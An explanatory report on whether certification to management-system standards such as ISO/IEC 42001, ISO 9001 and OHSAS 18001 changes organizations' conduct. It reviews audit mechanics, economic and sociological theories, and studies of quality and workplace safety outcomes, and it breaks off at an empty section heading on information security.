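# Do Certified AI Management Systems Change Model Behavior?

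## What a management-system certificate attests

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews by which an organization pursues its objectives in one area, such as product quality or environmental impact. International standards specify how such a system should work, and an outside auditor can certify that an organization follows one. The two most widely held certificates are for ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environment). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the management of artificial intelligence, and companies that build or use AI can seek certification to it.

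An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a company works, but customers and regulators mostly want to know what its AI systems do in real use, including what they refuse, what they get wrong and what they do without authorization. The certificate may still be a sign of how the systems behave, if well-managed companies field better-behaved ones. Because the AI standard is so new, most of the evidence relevant to this question comes from firms certified to older management-system standards.

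### Standards for processes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies founded shortly after the Second World War. Its first standards were technical specifications for products and manufacturing. *Managing a Better Environment* (Morrison, Cushing and colleagues, 2000) describes how ISO later began setting standards for whole management systems, first for quality and then, from September 1996, for the environment.

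ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 share a cycle called plan-do-check-act. In the planning stage of ISO 14001, for example, managers of a metal-plating shop whose rinse water contains nickel list the shop's effects on the environment, decide which matter most, and note the legal obligations that apply. They also write down an objective, such as 10% less nickel in the water within two years, with a budget and a responsible person. In the "do" stage, the staff learn a new rinsing procedure, use it and keep records. In the "check" stage, someone measures the nickel, and an internal auditor checks whether people follow the procedure. In the "act" stage, top management regularly reviews the results, orders corrections and sets the next objective. Under ISO 9001, a company applies the same cycle to its goods and services. It establishes what customers and the law require, controls design, purchasing and production,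 counts defects and complaints, and works to eliminate their causes.

The shop's managers chose the 10% figure themselves. ISO 14001 sets no limit on nickel, and ISO 9001 sets no maximum number of defective parts. If the managers had chosen 2%, an auditor would have had little ground for refusing the certificate, as long as the shop had followed the required steps and was working toward its target. A standard like this, which specifies how an organization must manage something but not the result it must reach, is called a process standard.

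Product tests and legal limits, unlike management-system certificates, set a fixed value for a measured result. A laboratory tests a bicycle helmet by dropping it onto an anvil with a weighted dummy head inside, and fails it if the measured shock exceeds a set value. The plating shop's discharge permit might cap the nickel in each liter of water that leaves the pipe, with a penalty for exceeding the cap. A shop can break its permit on a bad day despite excellent procedures, or stay within it for years without any because it does little plating.

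Morrison and colleagues, who studied ISO 14001 for the Pacific Institute, a Californian research group, wrote that the certificate shows that an organization has established a management system, not that it meets any minimum level of performance or even complies with the law. They therefore warned against reading it as a mark of a "green" company. For the same reason, government agencies that wanted to reward certified firms had begun to add requirements, such as public reporting of environmental results and programs to ensure legal compliance. Morrison and colleagues still saw an advantage in management systems, which can cover effects that few permits covered at the time, such as energy use, greenhouse gases and diffuse runoff, and which require a company to collect data it might not otherwise have.

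### From application to renewal

An organization can seek certification for the whole company, or for only one factory or product line. The certificate's scope statement lists the units, sites, products or activities covered. When AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024, the scope consisted of four named AI services. Auditors do not examine what lies outside the scope, so a customer who sees only a logo on a website cannot tell whether anyone has audited the management of the product on sale.

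Some standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, include a catalogue of specific safeguards, called controls. An organization using one of these standards writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and those it leaves out, with reasons. Two companies certified to the same standard may therefore use different controls, and neither has to publish its list.

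A company called a certification body performs the audit. Its auditors first read the policy, risk assessment, procedures, and internal audit reports to judge whether the organization is ready for a full audit. They then visit the organization, where they interview staff, watch people work, and follow individual cases through the records to see whether what happened matches the written procedure.

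An audit lasts only days or weeks, so auditors check a sample of records. If they draw 20 complaint files at random from 2,000 and staff mishandled 5% of the files, the chance that the sample contains no mishandled files is about 36% (0.95^20). If staff mishandled 1%, the chance is about 82%. A clean audit is therefore decent evidence that a fault is not widespread, but poor evidence that it never occurs. Experienced auditors do better than random sampling when they follow up on what looks odd, but nobody can give a general figure for how much better.

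Certification bodies say they audit more than documents. NSF, which sells such audits, describes them in *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16, 2026* as focusing "on effectiveness rather than paperwork". Effectiveness here means whether the system achieves the objectives that the organization set for itself.

An auditor who finds that the organization does not meet a requirement records a nonconformity. A minor nonconformity is an isolated lapse, such as a missing calibration record, and a credible plan to correct it is usually enough. A major one casts doubt on the whole system. If the plating shop had never done an internal audit, for example, it would have to correct this, and the certification body would have to verify the correction before issuing a certificate. The shop's failure to notice or act on a nickel reading above its own target would also be a nonconformity, though the reading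 alone would not.

Once the certification body is satisfied, someone there who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It is normally valid for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit of part of the system each year. AWS reported in November 2025 that its first surveillance audit had ended "with no findings", meaning the auditors recorded no nonconformity in what they examined. A renewal audit covers the whole system again before the certificate expires. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the organization stops meeting the requirements.

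### Who pays and who supervises

ISO writes the standards but does not issue certificates. It defines certification as written assurance by an independent body that a product, service or system "meets specific requirements". It advises organizations to evaluate several certification bodies before choosing one. The audited organization therefore chooses and pays its own auditor.

National accreditation bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany, supervise certification bodies through accreditation, the formal recognition that a certification body is competent to certify. (In health care, "accreditation" refers instead to the certificate a hospital itself receives.) Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for those who audit management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for AI. They recognize one another's work through an international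 association, Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI). Accreditation is voluntary. ISO notes that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable, but no outside body supervises the certificates it issues.

The latest revision of ISO 9001, published on September 16, 2026, illustrates how instructions pass down this chain. According to Global ACI (2026), national accreditation bodies must be ready to assess against the new edition by March 31, 2027, and certification bodies must declare by June 30, 2027 how they will make the change. From March 31, 2028, certification bodies may issue new accredited certificates only to the 2026 edition. Payments go up the chain, from firms to certification bodies and from certification bodies to accreditation bodies. The customers and neighbors who rely on the certificate pay nobody in the chain.

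Outsiders can't easily see how consistently the chain works. In 2000, Morrison and colleagues found that accredited certification bodies in the United States differed widely in their environmental expertise and in what their audits covered, and judged the results too inconsistent for use in public policy. Their finding predates ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets common rules for competence and procedure. They also complained that certified organizations need not publish their environmental results, which is still true. Audit reports normally stay between the certification body and its client. Even whether an organization is certified can be difficult to look up. There is an international database, IAF CertSearch, but DAkkS states in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not count it against German certification bodies if they don't take part. Researchers can therefore often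 learn that a firm has a certificate, but seldom what the auditors found.

### The same structure applied to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies a management system for developing, providing or using AI. It has the same layout as ISO 9001 and, as Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the same plan-do-check-act cycle, three-year certificate and yearly surveillance. The organization examines the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and sets its own objectives for dealing with them. The Estonian standards body EVS notes in its guide *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard suits organizations of any size, including those that only use AI bought from others. The standard's defining feature, according to Dhiman, is that it governs the organization's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The European Union's AI Act,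 by contrast, attaches obligations to particular AI systems based on their intended purpose. Certification does not show whether a company meets those obligations, as the certification body DQS acknowledges in *ISO 42001 explained*.

### How many certificates exist

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), the official yearly count, reports 1,611,729 valid ISO 9001 certificates covering 2,419,972 sites at the end of 2025, and 739,390 valid ISO 14001 certificates covering 1,246,566 sites. A site is a permanent location where an organization works, so one certificate can cover many sites. The 2025 survey is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, so there is no official series yet to show how fast certification to the AI standard is spreading.

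Even for the older standards, the series does not measure growth reliably. For ISO 9001, ISO (2017) counted 1,106,356 certificates at the end of 2016, and ISO counted 916,842 at the end of 2020. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a certification company's digest of the figures, shows 837,978 for 2023 and 1,474,118 for 2024, a rise of 76% in one year. Most of that rise reflects a gap in reporting. Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, notes that China did not report for 2023, and in 2024 China had 651,851 certificates, more than the entire increase. ISO cautions that its totals change with the number of certification bodies that take part. The same problem affects any use of these counts to measure how widely firms have adopted a standard.

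### Selection and treatment

In April 2026 ISO announced the current edition of ISO 14001, along with preliminary research in its favor. The press release, PR Newswire's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), describes a project led by the Standards Council of Canada on 83 countries between 1999 and 2022. A 1% increase in certifications was associated with a 0.14% decrease in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output. This correlation does not establish the benefit claimed in the title, because it could also arise if countries that were modernizing their industry or tightening their environmental laws also had more certifications.

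The same ambiguity hangs over comparisons between firms, and three questions help to sort it out:

- Were the certified firms better before they had the certificate? Such a difference is a selection effect.
- Does certification itself improve them? The change it causes is the treatment effect.
- If there is an improvement, does it come from the management system, or from the certificate and the audits that go with it?

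An invented example shows how easily the answers can be confused with one another. The table gives accidents per 1,000 workers in two successive years. The firms in the top row obtained a certificate between the first year and the second.

| Firms | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified between the two years | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| No management system, all firms | 100 | 90 | −10 |
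| No management system, only firms that started at 60 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Same management system, no certificate | 60 | 43 | −17 |

Comparing firms only in the year after certification can overstate its effect. Certified firms had 40 accidents that year and firms without a management system had 90, but 40 of that 50-accident difference already existed the year before, when no firm had a certificate. Tracking only the certified firms over time can also overstate the effect. Their accident rate fell by 20, but the rate at the other firms fell by 10, perhaps because all the firms had bought safer machines.

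One remedy is matching. The researcher pairs each certified firm with an uncertified one that resembled it beforehand, in size, industry and accident rate, and compares the pairs afterward. In the table this means setting the certified firms against those that also started at 60. The result is 40 against 50, or 10 fewer accidents. The other common remedy, difference-in-differences, accepts that the groups started at different levels and compares their changes:

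(40 − 60) − (90 − 100) = −20 + 10 = −10

Both methods estimate that the treatment reduces accidents by 10, and the other 40 of the apparent reduction of 50 is due to selection. Many studies combine the two methods, matching first and then comparing changes within the pairs.

Each method rests on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm. Matching can account only for recorded characteristics. If a new director who cares about safety both orders the certification and replaces the dangerous machines, no database will show it, and the benefit of the new machines will be attributed to the certificate. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without certification, the certified firms would have followed the same trend as the rest. Suppose these firms normally have 50 accidents, but sought certification after an unusually bad year with 60. The next year they would return to 50 by chance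 alone, and the general fall of 10 would bring them to 40. The table would look the same, even though certification had no effect. For this reason researchers like to have several years of data from before certification, to see whether the groups were moving in parallel. The surest protection is an experiment that assigns certification at random, but firms normally decide for themselves whether to get certified.

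A buyer choosing between suppliers can use a pure selection effect, since a certified firm in the example has fewer accidents whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know the treatment effect. In the example, forcing the uncertified firms to certify would lower their accident rate from 90 to about 80, still far above 40, and buyers could no longer use the certificate to tell firms apart because every firm would have one. Similarly, a customer who takes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a sign of a careful AI supplier needs only a selection effect, but someone who expects the standard to make AI systems behave better is relying on a treatment effect.

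The bottom row of the table helps separate the effect of the management system from that of the certificate. Firms can follow ISO 9001, ISO 14001 or ISO/IEC 42001 without an outside audit. In the example, firms that did so ended at 43 accidents, against 50 for comparable firms without a management system and 40 for certified firms. If these groups are otherwise alike, the system accounts for 7 of the 10 accidents avoided, and the certificate, with its deadlines and yearly visits, accounts for the other 3. Real data rarely allow this comparison. Certification is at least sometimes on public record, but nobody keeps a register of organizations that follow a standard without a certificate, so most studies can estimate only the joint effect of system and certificate.

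## Why certification might change conduct, and why it might not

Some theories of certification from economics, political science and sociology predict a treatment effect, others predict only a selection effect, and others predict neither.

### Certificates as signals

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) analyzed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Owners of used cars know whether their car is good, but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

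In Akerlof's model, this can destroy the market. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so both could gain from a sale. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, less than the price. Above 2, all the owners would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no cars are sold at any price.

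Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and certification, and observed that certification helps only if the certifier is credible. Able students at an unreliable school, for example, gain little from its diploma. How a supplier manages its work is as hard for buyers to see as the faults of a used car, so a credible certificate could help a careful supplier as a reliable school's diploma helps an able student.

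Whether certification changes conduct depends on which firms find the certificate worth getting. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when education separates more productive job applicants from less productive ones. An employer faces two kinds of applicant, worth 1 and 2 to the business, and cannot tell them apart. In money and effort, y units of education cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants forgo the required education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must exceed 1. More productive applicants get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this model makes nobody more productive.

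A certificate separates good firms from bad ones only if it costs good firms less than the extra money buyers pay for it, and costs bad firms more than that. Suppose buyers pay a certified supplier $200,000 more than an uncertified one. Certification costs a careful firm $60,000 and a careless firm $90,000, because the careless firm has more to fix. Although certification costs the careless firm more, it still gains $110,000, while the careful firm gains $140,000. Both therefore certify, and buyers cannot use the certificate to tell them apart. Now suppose passing the audit also requires results that the careful firm already achieves, but that the careless firm could reach only by spending another $250,000. The careless firm would have to spend $340,000 to earn $200,000, so only the careful firm certifies.

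Buyers may go on rejecting uncertified suppliers long after the certificate has stopped distinguishing among the rest. Spence showed how this can happen with education. If employers assume that anyone without a diploma is unproductive, every applicant gets one, and nobody wants to be the first to go without. Sorting can also fail when education comes only in large units, because one level may be too low to separate the groups and the next too expensive for anyone. A management-system certificate has only one level, so it may have the same problem.

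King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, applied both theories to ISO 14001. They cited evidence that cleaner firms can certify more cheaply, including a survey in which most managers believed this. But if certification cost cleaner firms $60,000 and other firms $90,000, and earned either a $200,000 premium, both would gain by certifying, so certification would not distinguish them. The paper also says that, under Spence's theory, no stable outcome exists in which all suppliers certify. Spence's paper describes one, so universal certification would not refute the theory.

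Two of their predictions are easier to test. The first is that firms with distant or foreign buyers should be more eager to certify, because those buyers can't easily observe the firms directly. King and colleagues found this pattern among American factories. The second is that certified firms should perform better than uncertified ones. If signaling is the whole explanation, this difference should be entirely a selection effect.

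### Reputation as payment for effort

If the premium in the invented example rose to $400,000, it would be worthwhile for the careless firm to spend $340,000 to reach the required results. The certificate would no longer distinguish the two firms, but the careless one would have improved. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) base their account of ISO 14001 on this kind of incentive. They treat the standard as a club in the economic sense, a group whose members share a benefit that outsiders cannot use. Here the benefit is the standard's good reputation. A factory that cleans up on its own gets little credit, because outsiders can't see most of what it does. A certified factory can advertise its membership, and one manager they interviewed flew an ISO 14001 flag on the site's flagpole.

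The name has to be worth a good deal to cover the cost. Potoski and Prakash cite estimates of $25,000 to over $100,000 per site for setting up the system and passing the first audit, and an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency put the average for large facilities at about $1 million. Potoski and Prakash's evidence for the name's value includes interviews with three plant managers and nine regulators. Only one manager thought the certificate impressed consumers. The regulators rated it more highly. One in Wisconsin called it the "gold standard" among programs of its type, but added that very few regulators would automatically pass a certified site.

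A shared name also encourages free riding. A firm that gets the certificate but neglects the work keeps all the savings, while every member shares the damage to the name. Akerlof's used-car market has a similar problem, because the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. The club therefore depends on its audits. Potoski and Prakash had doubts because firms with poor legal records can join and stay without improving those records, and because the standard seemed to lack a way to punish members who break its rules. However, certification bodies can suspend or withdraw certificates, so the deterrent depends largely on how often they do.

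Club theory predicts that firms' conduct improves after certification, and improves more than the conduct of firms that run the same system without a certificate. If the uncertified firms improved just as much, the reputation that comes with certification could not explain the improvement. The effect should also weaken as membership becomes universal. Potoski and Prakash found that certified American sites spent less time in violation of air-pollution rules, but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of why.

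### Learning from the system itself

Another possible reason is that a firm learns about its own work by running the management system. Firms break rules out of ignorance as well as by choice. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits deter deliberate violations, while the management system reduces ignorance by directing attention to the causes of problems. When the managers of the plating shop list their legal obligations, for example, they may find a permit condition that nobody there knew about. If they start measuring nickel every week, they may notice that it rises whenever a particular tank is in use, and find a worn seal.

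If firms improve through learning, they don't need a certificate to do so. Improvement should begin when a firm starts to use the system, which may be a year or more before it is certified, and firms that follow the standard without being certified should gain as much as certified ones. King and colleagues therefore tested separately for improvement after a firm adopts a management system and after it is certified. The gains should also be largest at firms that knew least about their own operations, and should taper off once firms have fixed the obvious faults.

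Outside auditors can add to the learning by spotting what the staff have missed, but they can also discourage it. Potoski and Prakash note that an audit may uncover legal violations, and that firms may be reluctant to look for problems if regulators can punish them for what they disclose. At the time, about 25 American states protected firms that promptly reported and corrected violations found through audits. Without such protection, a manager who fears the consequences may prefer not to measure the nickel.

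### Structure for show

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often adopt official departments, policies and procedures because the law, public opinion or professional custom treats them as proper. An organization that lacks these formal structures looks negligent, whether or not they would improve its work. Meyer and Rowan rejected the assumption that organizations actually run on their formal structure. For example, a company may commission economic forecasts that nobody there reads or believes, because the forecasts reassure investors and give managers an excuse if the plan fails.

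Rules adopted for this reason often fit daily work poorly. Following them strictly would make staff less efficient, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. According to Meyer and Rowan, organizations cope by decoupling, which means separating the formal structure from the actual work. Employees settle practical problems informally, goals become vague, and managers avoid measuring results. In their example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies cooperate by accepting credentials without scrutiny. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since staff who believe in the organization may work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good overall.

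The theory of decoupling predicts that daily work will depart from written procedures mostly where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools, and less where customers can inspect the product. Visits to certified sites on ordinary days could test this. If staff follow the written procedures as closely as they do when an auditor is present, even where output is hard to judge, the theory is wrong about certification.

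A firm can follow its rules faithfully and still not achieve what they were meant to achieve. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this gap between means and ends from the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan had made familiar. If a plating shop files a rinsing procedure and ignores it, the gap is between policy and practice. If its workers carry out every step but nickel levels don't change because the procedure was the wrong one, the gap is between means and ends. Bromley and Powell consider this second gap more common and more consequential today, as pressure grows on organizations to do what their policies require. They expect it to produce ever more complex internal structures and constant reform, and often to draw resources away from the organization's main purpose.

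Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, predicted that in "opaque" fields, stricter enforcement of voluntary social and environmental standards would raise compliance while results stagnated or got worse. A field is opaque when observers struggle to see what firms do, trace the effects and measure the results. Cheating is easy in such a field, so the makers of a standard write concrete, uniform rules and enforce them strictly. But the problems these standards address have complex causes that differ from place to place, so uniform rules fit many sites badly, and firms that must obey them to the letter have less room to find something better.

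Wijen's argument is conceptual and presents no new data. It is also weaker where results are easy to measure. For example, an inspector can test the water for nickel whatever procedure the shop uses. An AI system's behavior across millions of conversations is much harder to measure, or to trace to any one procedure at the company that built it, so AI management is closer to the opaque end.

### When the audited firm pays

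All of this assumes that auditors report their findings honestly. But firms choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who withholds certificates may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. Buyers seldom see audit reports, so they can't tell a strict audit from a lax one and have little reason to pay more for products that passed a strict one. This is Akerlof's problem applied to audits, and it could drive strict auditors out of the market. Accreditation exists partly to prevent this, and certification bodies also have their own reputations to protect. Still, King and colleagues, writing after a series of accounting scandals, warned that an outside audit doesn't guarantee honesty or ensure that a firm will keep up its practices once it has the certificate.

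A researcher could test this theory by changing who chooses and pays the auditor while keeping the firms and the standard the same, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, did. If payment matters, auditors who no longer depend on the firm should report more problems.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that when auditors can't readily check an activity, they check the organization's system for controlling it. Organizations respond by arranging their work to produce evidence auditors can use. This difficulty would remain even with independent auditors. An auditor can easily confirm from minutes and signatures that a risk review took place, but not that the participants thought hard about the risk. If Power is right, organizations should produce more records after certification, and still more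 under stricter audits, without necessarily improving anything the records leave out.

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, since one firm may learn from its management system while another with the same certificate maintains one only for appearances. In the table, "stricter auditing" means enforcing the existing standard more rigorously, without adding requirements about results.

| Theory | Who certifies | What changes afterward | What stricter auditing would do |
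|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling | Firms that already perform well, if the cost deters the others | Nothing; the lead existed before | Sort firms better, but only if it costs careless firms more than the premium |
| Club | Firms whose customers, neighbors or regulators value the name | Conduct improves, more than under the same system without a certificate | Deter free riders and improve conduct further |
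| Learning | Any firm; the certificate itself is incidental | Conduct improves once the system is in use, certified or not | Help where auditors spot missed faults, harm where firms stop looking for them |
| Decoupling of policy and practice | Firms under pressure to look well managed | Documents change, daily work does not | Bring daily work closer to the rules |
| Decoupling of means and ends | Firms under pressure to follow their own policies | Daily work changes, results do not | Raise compliance, with results no better and perhaps worse |
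| Auditor incentives | Almost any firm willing to pay | Little, because firms can pass without improving | Send firms to lenient competitors, unless the change binds all auditors |

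## Outcome records at firms certified for quality, worker safety and information security

Researchers can check these theories against records that firms did not write for their auditors, such as insurance claims, company registers and answers to compulsory government surveys. For quality management, most of these records cover business results such as sales and survival. For worker safety, they include injury counts at certified and uncertified workplaces, sometimes over many years. Information security is the closest of the three fields to AI, but hardly anyone has compared how often certified and uncertified firms suffer breaches.

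### Quality: survival, growth and defects

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched 471 Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with 471 that did not but had similar size, pay, sales, industry and injury records before adoption. A typical company had about 25 employees and $3 million in yearly sales. The adoption data cover 1995 to 2005. The injury figures come from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after an accident at work.

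The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. The working-paper version of *Quality Management and Job Quality* reports the same injury results and calls them "effects" of the standard. The published abstract more cautiously describes how outcomes change when employers adopt the standard.

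The survival result is too large to be a believable effect of certification. In one model in their online appendix, Levine and Toffel estimated that adopters' risk of closing was about 5% of the risk at matched companies. The comparison within pairs also rests on only 47 pairs, because in all the others both companies survived. An owner who expects to close or sell soon has little reason to pay for certification, so some of the uncertified companies may already have been close to closing or being sold. Levine and Toffel checked for this and found that the two groups were similarly creditworthy and paid their bills equally promptly, but such records would not show whether an owner was about to retire.

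The small fall in injuries may also not be due to certification. In the years before adoption, injury costs rose by roughly 25% at the future adopters and fell by about 4% at the matched companies. If some companies sought certification after an unusual run of accidents, their injury rates would probably have fallen anyway.

Faster growth doesn't show that a company's products got better. Signaling theory predicts growth even if production doesn't change, because a certificate brings in customers who refuse uncertified suppliers. Defect counts would be better evidence, but firms usually keep them private. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) used such data on 30 software products from one IT company. It examined assessors' ratings of how systematically the company developed software, on a scale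 called the Capability Maturity Model, rather than ISO 9001 certification. Products made with more mature processes had fewer defects. The processes took extra effort, but the company saved more than that by having fewer mistakes to fix. However, the study had no comparison group outside the company, and more experienced programmers or better tools could have arrived along with the better processes.

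Process management may also affect what firms invent. In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Benner and Tushman tracked patents and ISO 9000 certifications (the family that includes ISO 9001) in the paint and photography industries over 20 years. The more a firm engaged in process management, the larger the share of its new patents that built on knowledge it already had. Benner and Tushman concluded that refining existing technology had crowded out the search for new technology, and argued that routines designed to reduce variation favor small improvements over experiments. But firms in a maturing market might have turned toward refinement anyway, so the certifications may be partly a result of the shift.

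### Worker safety: the American and Danish studies

OHSAS 18001, published in 1999, was the leading international standard for managing worker safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. A certified organization had to identify hazards, assess the risks and monitor its safety measures, but the standard set no maximum number of accidents.

The strongest evidence in its favor comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Martin Cottam, chair of ISO's committee on worker safety, described the data on *The Future in Focus* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA. Ten certification bodies supplied the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified, just over 1,300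 certifications in total. The Bureau sends its survey to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to answer.

The Bureau picks workplaces at random, so many certified sites probably had no usable figures for the years before and after certification. *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022), an account of the same research by BSI, another certification company, gives the number of certified sites analysed as roughly 300.

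Sites that sought certification were already safer than comparable ones. According to Cottam, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a site would adopt the standard within two years, and each case serious enough to cause lost time was associated with 36% lower odds. Viswanathan and colleagues used matching and difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of certification, and found that it reduced injury and illness cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. Cottam called the evidence of a reduction in the most severe cases "rather imprecise".

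The 24% figure helps to answer the objection that employers can reduce the recorded number of days off by putting injured workers on light duties. If the certified sites had merely done this, cases with restricted duties should have become more common. But the survey relies on employers' own reports, so it cannot rule out that some injuries were never recorded.

A larger study in Denmark found no improvement after certification. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, linked a national register of certified workplaces to insurance records of accidents from 2010 to 2018. They compared 805 workplaces that became certified with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, the future adopters already had a 14% lower rate of severe accidents than the matched workplaces (a ratio of 0.86). Three years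 after certification, the ratio was practically unchanged at 0.85. The ratio for all reportable accidents did not fall either.

These results are hard to reconcile with an effect on severe accidents as large as the American one. A further 20% reduction would have lowered the Danish ratio from 0.86 to about 0.69. That is below the 95% confidence interval for the later ratio (roughly the range of values compatible with the data), which runs from 0.75 to 0.97.

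The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the American estimate is firmest for injuries and illnesses of all kinds, while the Danish study concentrated on severe accidents. Timing could also matter, since Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that their adopters' early lead could come from improvements made while preparing for certification rather than from self-selection. Toffel told BSI that the American team had looked several years back from certification, so its baseline may include more years from before preparation began.

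If preparation explains the difference, the results favor the learning theory. To test this, researchers would need to know when each workplace started using its system. The certification bodies in the American study supplied only the date of certification.

Whatever the explanation, certified workplaces in both countries had fewer accidents than similar uncertified ones. A buyer in either country can treat the certificate as useful evidence that a supplier is safer. A regulator who hopes to reduce accidents by requiring certification has only the American result to rely on.

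### Worker safety: weaker and conflicting evidence

In Spain the certificate was a poor guide even for buyers. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,898 certified firms with 3,249 uncertified ones. It used a national survey, published in 2010, in which interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
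|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified firms had the higher rate. This does not show that certification causes deaths, because certification was more common in dangerous industries and these averages do not compare firms within the same industry. Deaths are also so rare that a few accidents can change the rate. A firm may also have sought certification because of a death, since a bad safety record can bring pressure from customers, regulators and the public. Cottam mentioned two smaller Spanish studies that also found worse accident records at firms seeking certification.

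The Spanish data are also open to doubt. More than a third of the firms in the sample counted as certified, although most had fewer than 50 employees. By comparison, *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) cites 56,251 certifications worldwide in 2009. The survey team checked answers against outside data where it could, but some managers may have confused OHSAS 18001 with another safety program.

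A much smaller study shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate*, followed three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in one Iranian province from 1999 to 2009. At one certified company, the average yearly rate fell from 15.9 injuries per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterward, but it had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, the year before certification. At the other two certified companies, the rate hardly changed, from 4.1 to 3.8 and from 3.1 to 3.2. Across all six companies, Ghahramani and Summala found no reliable effect of certification on injury rates.

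The Iranian study covered so few companies that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the comparison companies were not closely matched. Ghahramani and Summala also suggested that staff might not have recorded some injuries, perhaps deliberately, and especially after certification. If so, even the improvement at the first company may be partly due to underreporting.

Lo and colleagues found a much more favorable result among 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. After certification, the firms did better than expected on safety, sales growth, labor productivity and profitability. The gains were larger at firms with complicated production or little slack between steps, where a mistake can spread quickly. However, some of these manufacturers may have certified only some of their factories, in which case company-wide figures can't show whether the improvement happened at the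 certified ones.

*Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) predates most of this research and reviews studies of safety management systems in general. Their search of eight databases found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 met their quality standards. They rated one of the 13 highly. The results were mostly favorable, though some studies found no effect, and none found harm. Robson and colleagues declined to recommend for or against such systems because the studies were few, mostly weak, and too different to combine.

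Results vary by industry in two Canadian programs that use other safety standards. IWH's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* reports that firms in British Columbia's Certificate of Recognition program had 12 to 17% fewer serious injuries that led to time off work than firms outside it from 2005 to 2012. The largest reductions were in forestry and construction. Claims for medical treatment alone did not differ, which makes simple underreporting a less likely explanation, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide.

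Construction firms in Ontario showed no clear benefit from a voluntary health and safety program. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months and compared them with similar firms outside the program. The pandemic complicated the evaluation because workers could claim compensation for COVID-19. Excluding those claims, injuries that caused lost time fell by 19% in manufacturing and 8% at larger firms, relative to the comparison group, with no apparent reduction at smaller firms or in health care. The overall evidence was limited, and the results for subgroups are more likely to be due to chance.

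### Information security

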